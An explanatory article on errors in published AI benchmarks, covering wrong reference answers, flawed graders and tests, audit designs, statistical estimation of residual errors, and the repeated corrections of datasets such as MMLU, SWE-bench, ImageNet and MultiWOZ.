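# Keeping AI benchmarks reliable after publication: expert re-annotation, repeated audits and repair

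## What goes wrong in a benchmark and how it is repaired

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the responses, that researchers use to measure and compare what AI models can do. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and some rely on them in decisions about safety. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that it used a coding benchmark to help track how far its models could act autonomously, a risk its safety policy covers. These uses assume that the tasks and marking are sound, but often some are not. People write the questions, answer keys and test programs, or gather them from exam papers, quiz websites and software archives, and mistakes enter at every stage. Researchers have had experts check many published benchmarks and have reissued them in corrected form, but later checks have often found errors in the corrected versions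 too.

### How a response becomes a score

A benchmark is a set of items, each of which is one question or task with everything needed to pose and grade it. An item has a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, and a grader, which decides whether a response passes. The grader may be a string comparison, a set of software tests, another AI model or a person.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, is a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. A model's score is the share of questions on which the letter it picks matches the answer key. One virology question asks for the term for a virus, such as influenza, that appears suddenly and spreads worldwide. The options are epidemic, endemic, pandemic and zoonotic. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the key has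 "endemic", so a model that correctly picks "pandemic" gets no point.

Coding benchmarks need a more elaborate grader, since a programmer can fix a fault in many ways. SWE-bench takes its items from 12 open-source Python projects. Each item is built from a real report of a problem and the developers' fix. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code without access to the tests. Some tests failed before the developers' fix and pass after it, so they check that the problem is gone. The others passed both before and after, and check that nothing else has broken. A response passes only if every test passes. In one sound item that OpenAI describes, a function in the algebra library sympy crashes on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the result, so any working fix passes.

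A grader can mark a correct response wrong (a false rejection) or mark a wrong or incomplete response correct (a false acceptance). Suppose a model solves a share *a* of the items, and the grader rejects a fraction *r* of its correct responses and accepts a fraction *f* of its incorrect ones. The reported score is then *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*. With *r* and *f* both at 6%, a model that truly solves 90% of the items scores 85.2%, and one that solves 30% scores 32.4%. False rejections lower the scores of strong models most, because those models give more correct responses, while false acceptances mostly raise the scores of weak ones.

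### Kinds of error

A model can fail a benchmark item because it made a mistake, because the grader did, or because the item itself is defective. A grader may, for example, miss a correct formula written in an equivalent form. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert re-grading of physics benchmarks, separates these three causes, of which only the first is evidence about the model's ability.

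The most obvious defect is a wrong reference answer. In the influenza question, it makes the grader reject the correct answer, "pandemic", and accept the wrong one, "endemic". When a program generates the reference answers, one error can make many of them wrong. The instructions in RuleArena Tax, a benchmark of tax calculations, do not allow one line of the calculation to fall below zero, but the program that produced the reference answers omitted this limit. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that adding it changed 27 of 300 answers.

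An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading, but the grader accepts only one. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt to sort some records, where the test passes only descending order by a field that the prompt never names. Other items leave out necessary information that a careful reader could not infer. An econometrics question in MMLU refers to an "equation 16" that the question does not include. A SWE-bench item built on the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores one of its settings, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning whose exact wording the developers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see. Both faults mainly cause false rejections, though a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question still earns the point.

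Even when a task is clear, a test that is stricter than the task can produce false rejections, in which correct answers fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an item that asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show type hints. The hidden tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so many valid solutions fail at the import. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a short-answer grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, found a task that asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but its grader searches the list for the drug's ordinary name, so any answer that follows the instructions fails.

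A test can also be too weak to catch a wrong solution, which is the main source of false acceptances. In an item from the web framework Django, the fix has to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test tries only a password that is already text, and *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counted 25 submitted patches that omit the conversion and still pass. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar weakness in an item from the plotting library seaborn. The fix has to handle missing data in either of two inputs, but the test covers only the case where both have missing data.

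Tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak have a common origin. SWE-bench takes its tests from developers who wrote them to check one particular change, not to judge every other way of making it. Tu and colleagues also suggest that benchmark makers fixate on their own solution and take its unstated choices for granted. They do not test this explanation, but it fits the pylint and scikit-learn cases well.

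The last kind of fault is a broken environment. Coding and agent tasks run inside a container, a packaged system with its own files and tools, and a fault there can block a correct solution. Wang and colleagues give the example of a task whose instructions are to inspect a project's history with the program git, although the container doesn't include git. A sound item can also become faulty after release without anyone editing it. Among the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the Terminal-Bench team (2026) found nine that relied on outside software or data that had changed since publication. The team also found eight that allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach to finish reliably.

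The most common faults in a benchmark depend on how it is graded. Wang and colleagues ran an AI auditor over 168 benchmarks. In mathematics benchmarks, where grading usually means checking a final answer, 65% of the serious problems the auditor reported were in the instructions. In safety benchmarks, which often need an AI model or a detailed rubric for grading, 51% were in the grading. These proportions are rough, because people who reviewed 56 of the auditor's serious findings fully confirmed 73% of them.

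### Repairs and what they do to old scores

Repairing a benchmark can make old scores incomparable with new ones. In its notes on version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team sorts changes by what they require of people with old results. Changes to what the model sees or works with require running the model again, changes to the grader require regrading the stored responses, and changes to documentation leave the old scores valid.

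Relabelling replaces a wrong reference answer. The question stays the same, so the model's existing answers only need to be regraded. The difficulty is knowing the right answer. In OpenExempt, a benchmark on protecting property from creditors, *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* found an item that supplies \$4,450 as a solved intermediate amount but has \$8,200 as its final reference answer. The conflict shows that something is wrong, but not which figure a court would accept.

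Fixing the grader also leaves the models' existing responses usable. SWE-bench's software reads test results from a printed log. In the UTBoost work, Yu and colleagues found that the software misread test names when a log entry ran over more than one line. They corrected the log reader, added tests and regraded patches that developers of coding agents had already submitted, so nobody had to run a model again. Across two subsets of SWE-bench, they found that 345 patches previously counted as passes were wrong.

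After an item is rewritten, models have to attempt it again, because their old results don't show how they would do on the new version. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database language, while its tests expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL. The team rewrote the task around PostgreSQL throughout, so a model that failed the old version might pass the new one. Models also have to be rerun after repairs to the environment.

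When items are removed from a benchmark, anyone who kept the result for each item can recompute old scores over the items that remain. But removal also changes how hard the benchmark is. Dropping impossible items raises every score, and dropping items that every model solves lowers every score, even though the models haven't changed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks. Two had reached saturation, the point at which an item or a whole benchmark no longer separates the leading models. Two had public solutions, which raises the risk of contamination, meaning that items or answers end up in a model's training data. Models refused two others, and the last two had faults that the team could not resolve. Removing many items can produce a verified variant, which is a reissue of all or part of a benchmark whose items have passed a further check. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a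 set of 500 items that software developers screened for OpenAI.

The most drastic repair is to replace the whole benchmark. Old and new scores then can't be compared unless someone runs the same models on both, and the replacement has errors of its own. Gema and colleagues note that MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU, still contains mistakes from the original. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

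Repairing a benchmark can raise or lower scores, depending on which errors the repair removes. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports that scores rose by up to 12 percentage points after fixes to Terminal-Bench 2.0 that mostly removed false rejections. In the SWE-ABS study, stronger tests on SWE-bench Verified lowered the top system's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the benchmark version is given with it.

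### One round of re-annotation: MMLU-Redux

Finding the faults usually requires re-annotation, in which people judge existing items again and record new labels or verdicts. MMLU-Redux (Gema et al.) is a well-documented example. Fourteen experts, all co-authors of the paper, examined 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, for a total of 5,700.

For each question, the annotator checked in order whether the question was clear and contained enough information, whether the options were clear, how many options were correct and, if exactly one was, whether it matched the key. The first failed check determined the error class, so a question that was both unclear and wrongly keyed counted as unclear. Annotators searched for the question's original source and looked at the answer given there, but could overrule it. If they found no source, they looked for evidence in places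 such as textbooks and government websites. They could also mark a question as needing more expertise than they had.

| Error class | Estimated share of all MMLU questions | Virology, out of 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad question clarity | 2.47% | 14 |
| Bad options clarity | 0.44% | 2 |
| No correct answer | 0.62% | 4 |
| Multiple correct answers | 1.54% | 4 |
| Wrong reference answer | 1.42% | 33 |
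| All errors | 6.49% | 57 |

The overall error rate of 6.49% weights each subject by its number of questions. Virology has the highest error rate, at 57%, but only 166 questions. Professional law has 1,534 questions and an error rate of 18%, so it contributes about three times as many expected errors. In nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, the annotators found no errors.

MMLU-Redux is an audit, a systematic check of a published benchmark for errors, whether or not anyone then changes it. It is a random audit because it samples items at random within each subject, so its results can be used to estimate the error rate of the whole benchmark. A targeted audit checks items that seem suspect, such as those that strong models fail, so its error rate cannot be generalized to the other items in the same way.

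The error labels are themselves judgements. Gema and colleagues had three annotators label the same questions in five subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a question had an error at all, kappa was 1.0 for formal logic and 0.95 for college chemistry, but only 0.67 for virology. The 57% figure for virology, the most striking result, is therefore somewhat uncertain.

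In professional law and formal logic, some models matched MMLU's answer key at least as often on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the key in training. That is possible, but most of the faulty questions in those two subjects have several correct answers, so a model that picks one of them has a fair chance of matching the key.

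MMLU-Redux also stopped short of a full repair. The annotators could suggest better answers, but the dataset keeps MMLU's original wording and answer key and adds error labels so that users can filter out faulty questions. The annotators did not examine another 8,342 questions. If these resemble the sample, roughly 570 of them are faulty, but this round did not identify which ones. Gema and colleagues expected mistakes in their own labels too, and set up a procedure for users to propose corrections.

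Other benchmarks have already been checked more than once. *Fantastic Bugs* reports invalid questions that an earlier systematic revision had missed in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in MMLU's high-school mathematics. It also counts faults in the grader, which the earlier revision left out, so some of the additional errors may come from a wider definition rather than a closer check. Tu and colleagues found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, after its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed it several times; the creators confirmed all 12. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, had follow-up audits soon after its release. These cases raise the question of whether a benchmark stays reliable once experts have checked it, or whether each new check finds more errors.

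## What an audit can show about the errors that remain

The number of errors an audit finds depends on how many the benchmark contains, which items the auditors checked, and how many errors they missed. If a second audit finds more errors, its reviewers may have been more careful, or they may have checked different items. To estimate the residual error, meaning the errors left after an audit, auditors need to know how they chose their items and how often they miss an error.

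### Random and targeted audits

The margin of error of a random audit depends on how many items it samples. *SALUS* (2026) reports faults in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, so the rate for the full set of 1,534 probably lies between about 27% and 41%.

A narrower margin requires far more checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of 30,908 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each carry one of 1,000 class labels. Corrected labels already existed for these images and differed from the originals in 8.09% of cases. Two versions of the paper's method needed medians of 1,394 and 1,539 checks to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. Some of these checks are needed because the method lets auditors stop as soon as the margin is narrow enough. If the sample size is fixed in advance,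 the textbook formula gives about 740 checks.

Random samples work worst when errors are rare. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (Chung, Krishnan and Kraska, 2016) used a list of 858 restaurants in which 106 of 367,653 possible pairs were duplicates. A random 2% of the pairs is more than 7,000 comparisons but contains only about two duplicates on average. Four such samples gave very different estimates of the total number of duplicates, even with a perfect checker.

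A targeted audit finds more errors for the same effort, but it gives only a minimum for the number of errors in the whole benchmark. MMLongBench-Doc has 1,082 questions about 135 long PDF documents. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) examined questions that one AI system had answered confidently and scored zero on, and changed 106 annotations. In 26 cases the question was sound and the recorded answer was wrong. One of these questions asked how Amazon's allowance for returned goods had changed over a year. The reference answer was 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the change was −60.3%. Ten other questions could not be answered because the benchmark came with the wrong PDF.

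The 106 changes affect 10% of the annotations, but Zhang says they come from a biased sample and that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured". When the system gave the same wrong answer as the reference, the question did not look suspect. Zhang also did not fully audit the questions that ask for a count or a complete list, which are the hardest to verify. The overall error rate is therefore at least 10%, provided the corrections are right.

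Auditors can combine the two designs by checking suspect groups of items heavily and the rest lightly, then weighting each group's error rate by its size. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) did this for CyberGym, a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Two rounds of labelling by language models had agreed on 1,400 tasks, and people re-checked 90 of them, taking extra from the groups that the models had labelled as faulty. The only errors they found were two wrong labels among 25 tasks drawn from a group of 149. The raw rate, 2 in 90 or 2.2%, is too high because the sample included a disproportionate number of suspect tasks. The weighted rate is (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%, which is about 12 wrong labels. The paper does not treat 0.85% as an upper bound, since the groups in which reviewers saw no error may still contain some.

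### When reviewers find no errors

A benchmark can still contain errors when a sample of it has none. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The MMLU-Redux annotators found no errors in 100 philosophy questions, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. In the CyberGym re-check, reviewers found no mistakes in 40 tasks that the models had passed as sound, so up to about 7% of such tasks could still be faulty.

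Medical researchers use the same rule for drug trials in which nobody reports a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The rule holds only if the benchmark's reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, the limit must be divided by 0.6, so 3% becomes 5%.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, and often they are not. In *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a language model turned competition mathematics problems into small programs. Each program generates a family of new problems with different numbers or wording and computes their answers. Six PhD-level auditors solved 220 of these problems without seeing the code and compared their answers with the programs'. A senior auditor ruled on disagreements. They accepted all 220, but 11 only restated the original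 problem, which leaves 209 new ones.

With no errors in 209 items, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%. But the 209 items belong to only 149 families, and all items in a family get their answers from the same program. If that program is wrong, as the one behind RuleArena Tax was, its answers to the family's other items are probably wrong too, so checking a second item adds little evidence. Counting each family once raises the limit to 2.0%.

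Some evidence suggests that the VeRA auditors could find errors. Cheng and colleagues also generated harder problems by changing the calculation itself, and experts passed only 75.4% of those 2,299 items in the first audit. The faults included programs that mishandled boundary cases and questions that could be read in two ways. This makes the clean result for the simpler items more credible, though errors in those items might be of a different kind and harder to notice.

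### Why errors gather among the items that models fail

Suppose people submit 2,000 questions for a new benchmark and 5% of them, or 100, have wrong reference answers. Models fail 98 of those 100, since a correct response doesn't match the key. They also fail 15% of the other 1,900, or 285, because those questions are hard. About 26% of the 383 failed questions therefore have wrong reference answers. A benchmark builder who keeps only the questions that current models fail raises the error rate about fivefold without introducing any new errors.

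In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two separate teams had relabelled. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. That share rises to 28% among the images that one standard classifier gets wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main test get wrong.

Guo describes the relation as *θ* = *πc*/*f*, where *θ* is the share of wrong labels among the images that the models fail, *π* the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *c* the share of wrongly labelled images that the models fail, and *f* the share of all images that they fail. Wrong labels are more common among the failures than in the whole set whenever *c* is larger than *f*. Guo's figures imply that all 66 classifiers fail about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only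 11% of the images that all 66 fail are correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what the builder of a hard test wants.

Several published benchmarks were built by keeping items that models failed. ImageNet-Hard started from images that one model could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. Even after 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed, Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet-Hard images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo also lists Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks built from questions that current models fail.

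Reviewing items after the screening may remove many of the errors it brings in. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier misclassified, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. One annotator who labelled a sample without seeing the models' responses found 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself. In AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures that had fooled models, Guo expected more disputed answers than in an ordinary set but found fewer, 10.5% against 19.2%. Guo suggests this is because AdVQA's builders had removed questions that annotators judged invalid. Guo proposed this explanation only after seeing the result, and the ImageNet-A figure rests on one person's judgement, so neither case establishes how well such a review works.

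The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark near saturation, even if nobody selected its items for difficulty. On the same 2,000 questions, a stronger model that fails only 2% of the sound ones would have 38 real failures and 98 caused by wrong reference answers, so 72% of its apparent mistakes would be faults in the benchmark. It would score 93%, and even a perfect model could hardly get above 95%. Zhang notes that such a ceiling is "indistinguishable, from outside, from a ceiling on the models".

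Some well-known benchmarks have already reached this point. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) looked for questions on which several models disagreed with the reference answer or with each other, and then checked them. In four benchmarks, including the school mathematics set GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was larger than the error rate reported for leading models, so the models must have received credit on some of the faulty questions. The paper calls its counts a lower bound because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the reference answer.

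### Checking only the failures

Errors are easiest to find among failed items, but correcting only those items biases the score upward. Suppose a model scores 82 on a benchmark of 100 items, and the grader has made five false rejections and three false acceptances, so the true score is 84. An auditor who reviews only the failures can find the five false rejections but not the three false acceptances, and reports 87, which is further from the true score than the original 82.

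Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against it. In its worked example, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A more reliable test then settles the nine disagreements and supports the new test in eight. If the researchers count those eight as agreements, the figure rises to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients they agreed on, whom nobody re-checked, so the new test was right for 212 of the 220, or 96.4%.

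The new test corresponds to the model being benchmarked, and the older test to the answer key. Re-checking only the disagreements can turn them into agreements but can't turn agreements into disagreements, so the apparent score can't fall. The FDA points out that even re-checking by coin flip would raise the score. Its remedy is to check at least a sample of the agreements too, which for a benchmark means a random sample of the responses that passed.

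Guo's rescoring of ImageNet-Hard suggests how large this bias can be. A lenient method added the newly found classes to the accepted answers but kept the old labels, so a model could only gain. The best model rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. A strict method accepted only classes that annotators had found in the image, and left out images with no ImageNet class. Under this method, the same model went from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. It gained credit on 26% of its original errors and lost credit on 13% of its original successes. The two methods cover slightly different sets of images, but most of the eight-point gain seems to come from adding new answers without removing wrong ones.

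### What repeated passes leave behind

Repeating an audit can catch errors that the first pass missed, but only those that the reviewers are able to notice. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 errors and that each pass catches 60% of those still present. If every error is equally easy to find, 40 remain after the first pass, 16 after the second and about 6 after the third. Now suppose that the reviewers can't notice 30 of the errors, perhaps because they lack the necessary knowledge. Each pass still catches 60% of the others still present, but at least 30 errors will remain however many times these reviewers repeat the audit.

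| Pass | Found, if reviewers can see all 100 errors | Remaining | Found, if 30 are invisible to them | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 42 | 58 |
| 2 | 24 | 16 | 17 | 41 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 34 |

In both cases, each pass finds about 40% as many errors as the one before. Reviewers who found 42, then 17, then 7 would reasonably expect about four more, although 34 remain. A shrinking yield shows that more review of the same kind will find few further errors, but the benchmark may still contain many that such review misses. Chung and colleagues developed a formal method for estimating the remaining errors from such diminishing returns, but they state that it excludes errors that even an unlimited number of workers would not detect.

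An automatic audit missed most of the wrong labels in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for classifying scanned documents. The benchmark's labels come from tags that non-specialists gave the documents for use in lawsuits. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested a common method that trains a model on the existing labels and flags those to which the model assigns a low probability. The method's estimate of the error rate was 2% to 6%, but human reviewers found a wrong or uncertain label on 11.8% of the pages. Depending on the setup, the method caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. Many of the mistakes followed the same pattern, which the model learned from the labels, so running the method again would find few of the remaining errors. The human review took seven annotators about two years.

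A simple automatic check can sometimes catch errors that repeated reading misses. One MMLongBench-Doc question asked for "another two companies" with a phone number in a slide deck that listed only one. In two passes, reviewers concluded that no company fitted the description, which would have made "none" an acceptable answer. The mistake was discovered only when an automatic test for an empty set found one company. Zhang warns that if such a change gets through, the benchmark will keep accepting a wrong answer and no later step will flag it.

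The catch rate also varies between benchmarks. Guo had two AI models judge labels and counted an error only when both reported one. The models together caught 72% of the wrong labels in one set of ImageNet images, 40% in a sample from ImageNet-Hard, and one of the 14 that the human annotator had identified in the ImageNet-A sample. The annotator also missed 4 of 14 wrong labels in a set of test images with known answers.

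Auditors can measure what share of errors they catch by planting known errors among the items, a method software engineers tried decades ago. But Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, cite the objection that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, auditors will overestimate the share they catch and underestimate the number of errors that remain.

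### Estimating the total from overlap

Two reviewers who search the same items separately can estimate the total number of errors without planting any. Suppose one finds 30 errors and the other finds 25, with 15 in common. The second reviewer found 15 of the first reviewer's 30, which suggests that the second reviewer catches about half of all errors. The total would then be about 50. Together the reviewers found 40 different errors, so about ten remain. In general, the estimate is *N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors found by each reviewer and *m* is the number found by both.

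*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to 1896, when Petersen used it to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. Lincoln reinvented it in 1930 to count waterfowl. The biologists caught animals, marked and released them, and counted the marked ones in a second catch. In an audit, an error counts as marked if the first reviewer has already found it.

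The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose there are 200 errors, 100 easy to find and 100 hard, and each reviewer catches 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each then finds 90 errors on average, with 65 in common (64 easy and 1 hard), and the formula gives about 125. Since the reviewers have found 115 different errors, they would expect about ten more, although 85 remain. This happens even if the reviewers work independently, because the same errors are easy for both. Errors that neither reviewer could detect would not affect the estimate at all.

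Briand and colleagues tested the method on software requirements documents with known defects, which professionals at NASA had inspected. One, a 17-page specification for a cash machine, had 29 defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend using at least four, with a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Most benchmark audits have two or three reviewers per item, so their overlap estimates are better read as rough minimums.

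Reviewers can also influence each other or share a source. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem in counting patients. The doctors who record a diagnosis in the hospital database often also report the case to other registers, so the sources overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, because two aren't enough to tell whether they depend on each other. Two benchmark reviewers who consult the same textbook, or two AI auditors with similar training, could make the estimate too low in the same way. If reviewers instead divide the work by speciality, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high.

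False alarms also raise the estimate. If each of the two reviewers in the first example also reported a different five sound items as faulty, the formula would give 35 × 30/15, or 70 instead of 50. Chung and colleagues therefore base their estimate on how often the majority verdict on an item changes as more reviewers look at it, which a single mistaken report affects less.

### Disagreement and questions without a single answer

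All of these calculations assume that each item is either faulty or sound, but careful reviewers often disagree about which it is. The two human relabellings of ImageNet differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of the images, and give overall error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%. Part of the gap arises because people in one project marked every noticeable object from scratch, while people in the other accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed.

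An error rate depends on how auditors treat unclear items. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) excludes items on which people could not agree on one correct label from both the error rate and the corrected scores, because nobody can say how such items should be scored. The resulting rate covers only errors with a clear correction, so a benchmark full of ambiguous items could still have a fairly low error rate.

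The FDA warns against dropping unclear results and suggests calculating the figures twice, first counting all the unclear results one way and then the other. Guo does this for ImageNet-A. The annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 sampled images, and the 10% error rate covers only the other 140. The rate for all 200 is 7% if the 60 undecided images are all sound and 37% if they are all faulty.

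Disputed items are also more common among the questions that models fail. In VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures, the official answer to each question is the most common of ten human answers. In Guo's sample of 50,000 questions, 19% had an official answer that fewer than half of the ten people gave. Among the questions that all six tested models failed, 66% did. A low score on such questions may reflect disagreement among people more than a weakness in the models.

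When an item has two defensible answers, replacing one reference answer with another leaves it ambiguous. In 38 of the 106 corrections to MMLongBench-Doc, Zhang changed the question instead. One question asked for a company's "total debt", which depends on which of the several kinds of borrowing and lease obligations in its accounts are counted. Zhang first specified all debt plus all lease liabilities. This made it clear that leases count but created a new ambiguity, because another \$41 million of short-term borrowing appeared in a note to the accounts. The final version names the exact lines of the balance sheet.

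In other cases the reference answers followed no consistent rule. For 14 questions that asked how many cats or tigers appear in a document that has none, the reference answer was 0, but for 56 others of much the same form it was "Not answerable". Zhang reviewed all 208 unanswerable questions and decided to accept "none" only if the page or picture exists and the object is verifiably absent from it, which was true for 14 of the 208. Questions about pages beyond the end of a document stay unanswerable.

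Zhang left about 95 further questions unchanged. A capable system disagreed with their reference answers, but Zhang could not prove those answers wrong. If all of these answers proved faulty, the known share of defective annotations in MMLongBench-Doc would rise from 10% to 19%.

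## Datasets that were corrected several times

Several widely used datasets have been corrected two or more times. When a later round changes a label, either the earlier reviewers missed an error, their repair introduced one, or the new reviewers follow a different rule about what counts as correct. A dataset is converging if successive checks that apply the same rule find fewer errors. Of five datasets with long records of correction, none shows such a steady decline across the whole dataset, although some kinds of mistake have become rarer in miniF2F and ImageNet.

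### MultiWOZ

MultiWOZ is a collection of more than 10,000 written conversations between a person looking for hotels, restaurants, trains or attractions and a person playing a booking assistant. After each user message, the assistant recorded everything the user had asked for so far as a list of slots and values, such as "hotel area: east". A model has to reproduce this list, called the dialogue state. The usual score, joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns on which the model gets every slot right, so a single wrong label can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

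MultiWOZ 2.0 came out in 2018, and *MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019) lists its most common faults. Some values were annotated a turn late, some were in the wrong slot, and others were missing. People went through the conversations turn by turn, and scripts changed the spelling of names to match the database. These corrections changed 32% of the state annotations, across 40% of the turns.

Many faults remained in version 2.1. *Multi-domain Dialogue State Tracking as Dynamic Knowledge Graph Enhanced Question Answering* (2019) sorted one model's errors on that version by cause. Wrong labels accounted for 28% of them, and another 28% arose because annotators disagreed about whether to record details that the user had only confirmed. These are shares of the model's errors, so they don't give an error rate for the dataset.

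*MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) found 3,128 turns in version 2.1 whose labels contained values that had not yet appeared in the conversation. In one case the user wants a taxi to reach a restaurant by the booked time of 11:00, but the labelled time is 10:45. The team changed the dialogue state on 17.3% of user turns. Most of these changes added alternative wordings, such as "6pm" beside "18:00", because version 2.2 accepts any listed wording and version 2.1 accepted only one. This round therefore mostly changed the rule for which wordings count, and the scores of the three models tested moved by less than 1.5 points.

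Two later repairs of MultiWOZ used opposite rules for values that came from the assistant rather than the user. When a user asked for a museum and the assistant suggested one in the centre, for example, some annotators recorded "centre" as part of the user's request and others didn't. *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (Qian, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) found inconsistent labels in about 70% of the conversations and added the missing values, most of which came from the assistant's messages. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021) observed that most conversations left such values out, so it removed them, except for the name of a place that the user asks more about. Either rule makes the labels more consistent, but some labels that are right under one are wrong under the other.

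Versions 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 of MultiWOZ are separate corrections of version 2.1. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020) corrected dialogue states as well as dialogue acts, which are labels for what each message does, such as asking for information or giving it. For version 2.4, Ye and colleagues decided against building on 2.2 because its lists of accepted wordings were incomplete and sometimes ambiguous. "Peking", for example, could mean a restaurant or a university. They themselves relabelled the 2,000 conversations in the validation and test sets, going through them twice in a month.

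| Version | Starts from | Turns with a changed dialogue state | SUMBT score | TRADE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (2018) | – | – | 48.8% | 48.6% |
| 2.1 (2019) | 2.0 | 40% | 49.0% | 45.6% |
| 2.2 (2020) | 2.1 | 17% of user turns | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| 2.3 (2020) | 2.1 | – | 52.9% | 49.2% |
| 2.4 (2021) | 2.1 | 41%, validation and test only | 61.9% | 55.1% |

Version 2.4 changed about as large a share of turns as version 2.1 had, but these shares can't show whether MultiWOZ was converging on correct labels. A wrong value usually stays in the record on later turns, so one mistake can make several turns wrong. Some of the changes also reflect new rules. Ye and colleagues standardised spellings, and more than 10% of the faults they corrected were values that their rule on suggestions made unnecessary.

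The scores in the table are Ye and colleagues' figures for two models, SUMBT and TRADE. Version 2.4 keeps the training data of version 2.1, so the rises of about 13 points for SUMBT and 9 for TRADE come from changes to the validation and test labels. The two models scored about the same on version 2.0 but are almost seven points apart on 2.4. Comparing one model's score on 2.1 with another's on 2.4 would give only weak evidence of which model is better.

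Two checks suggest that the repairs introduced few errors. Ye and colleagues asked five computer science students to compare the old and new labels in 50 test conversations. The students preferred the new label on about 20% of turns and the old one on about 1%. Most of the turns where they preferred the old label involved the word "hotel", which can mean a type of building or any place to stay. Ye and colleagues had used the whole conversation to decide which the user meant, while the students relied on what the user had said up to that point. Qian and colleagues used scripts to correct the training and validation data, then checked 100 conversations that the scripts had changed and 100 that they hadn't. They found three wrong corrections in the changed conversations and four missed errors in the unchanged ones.

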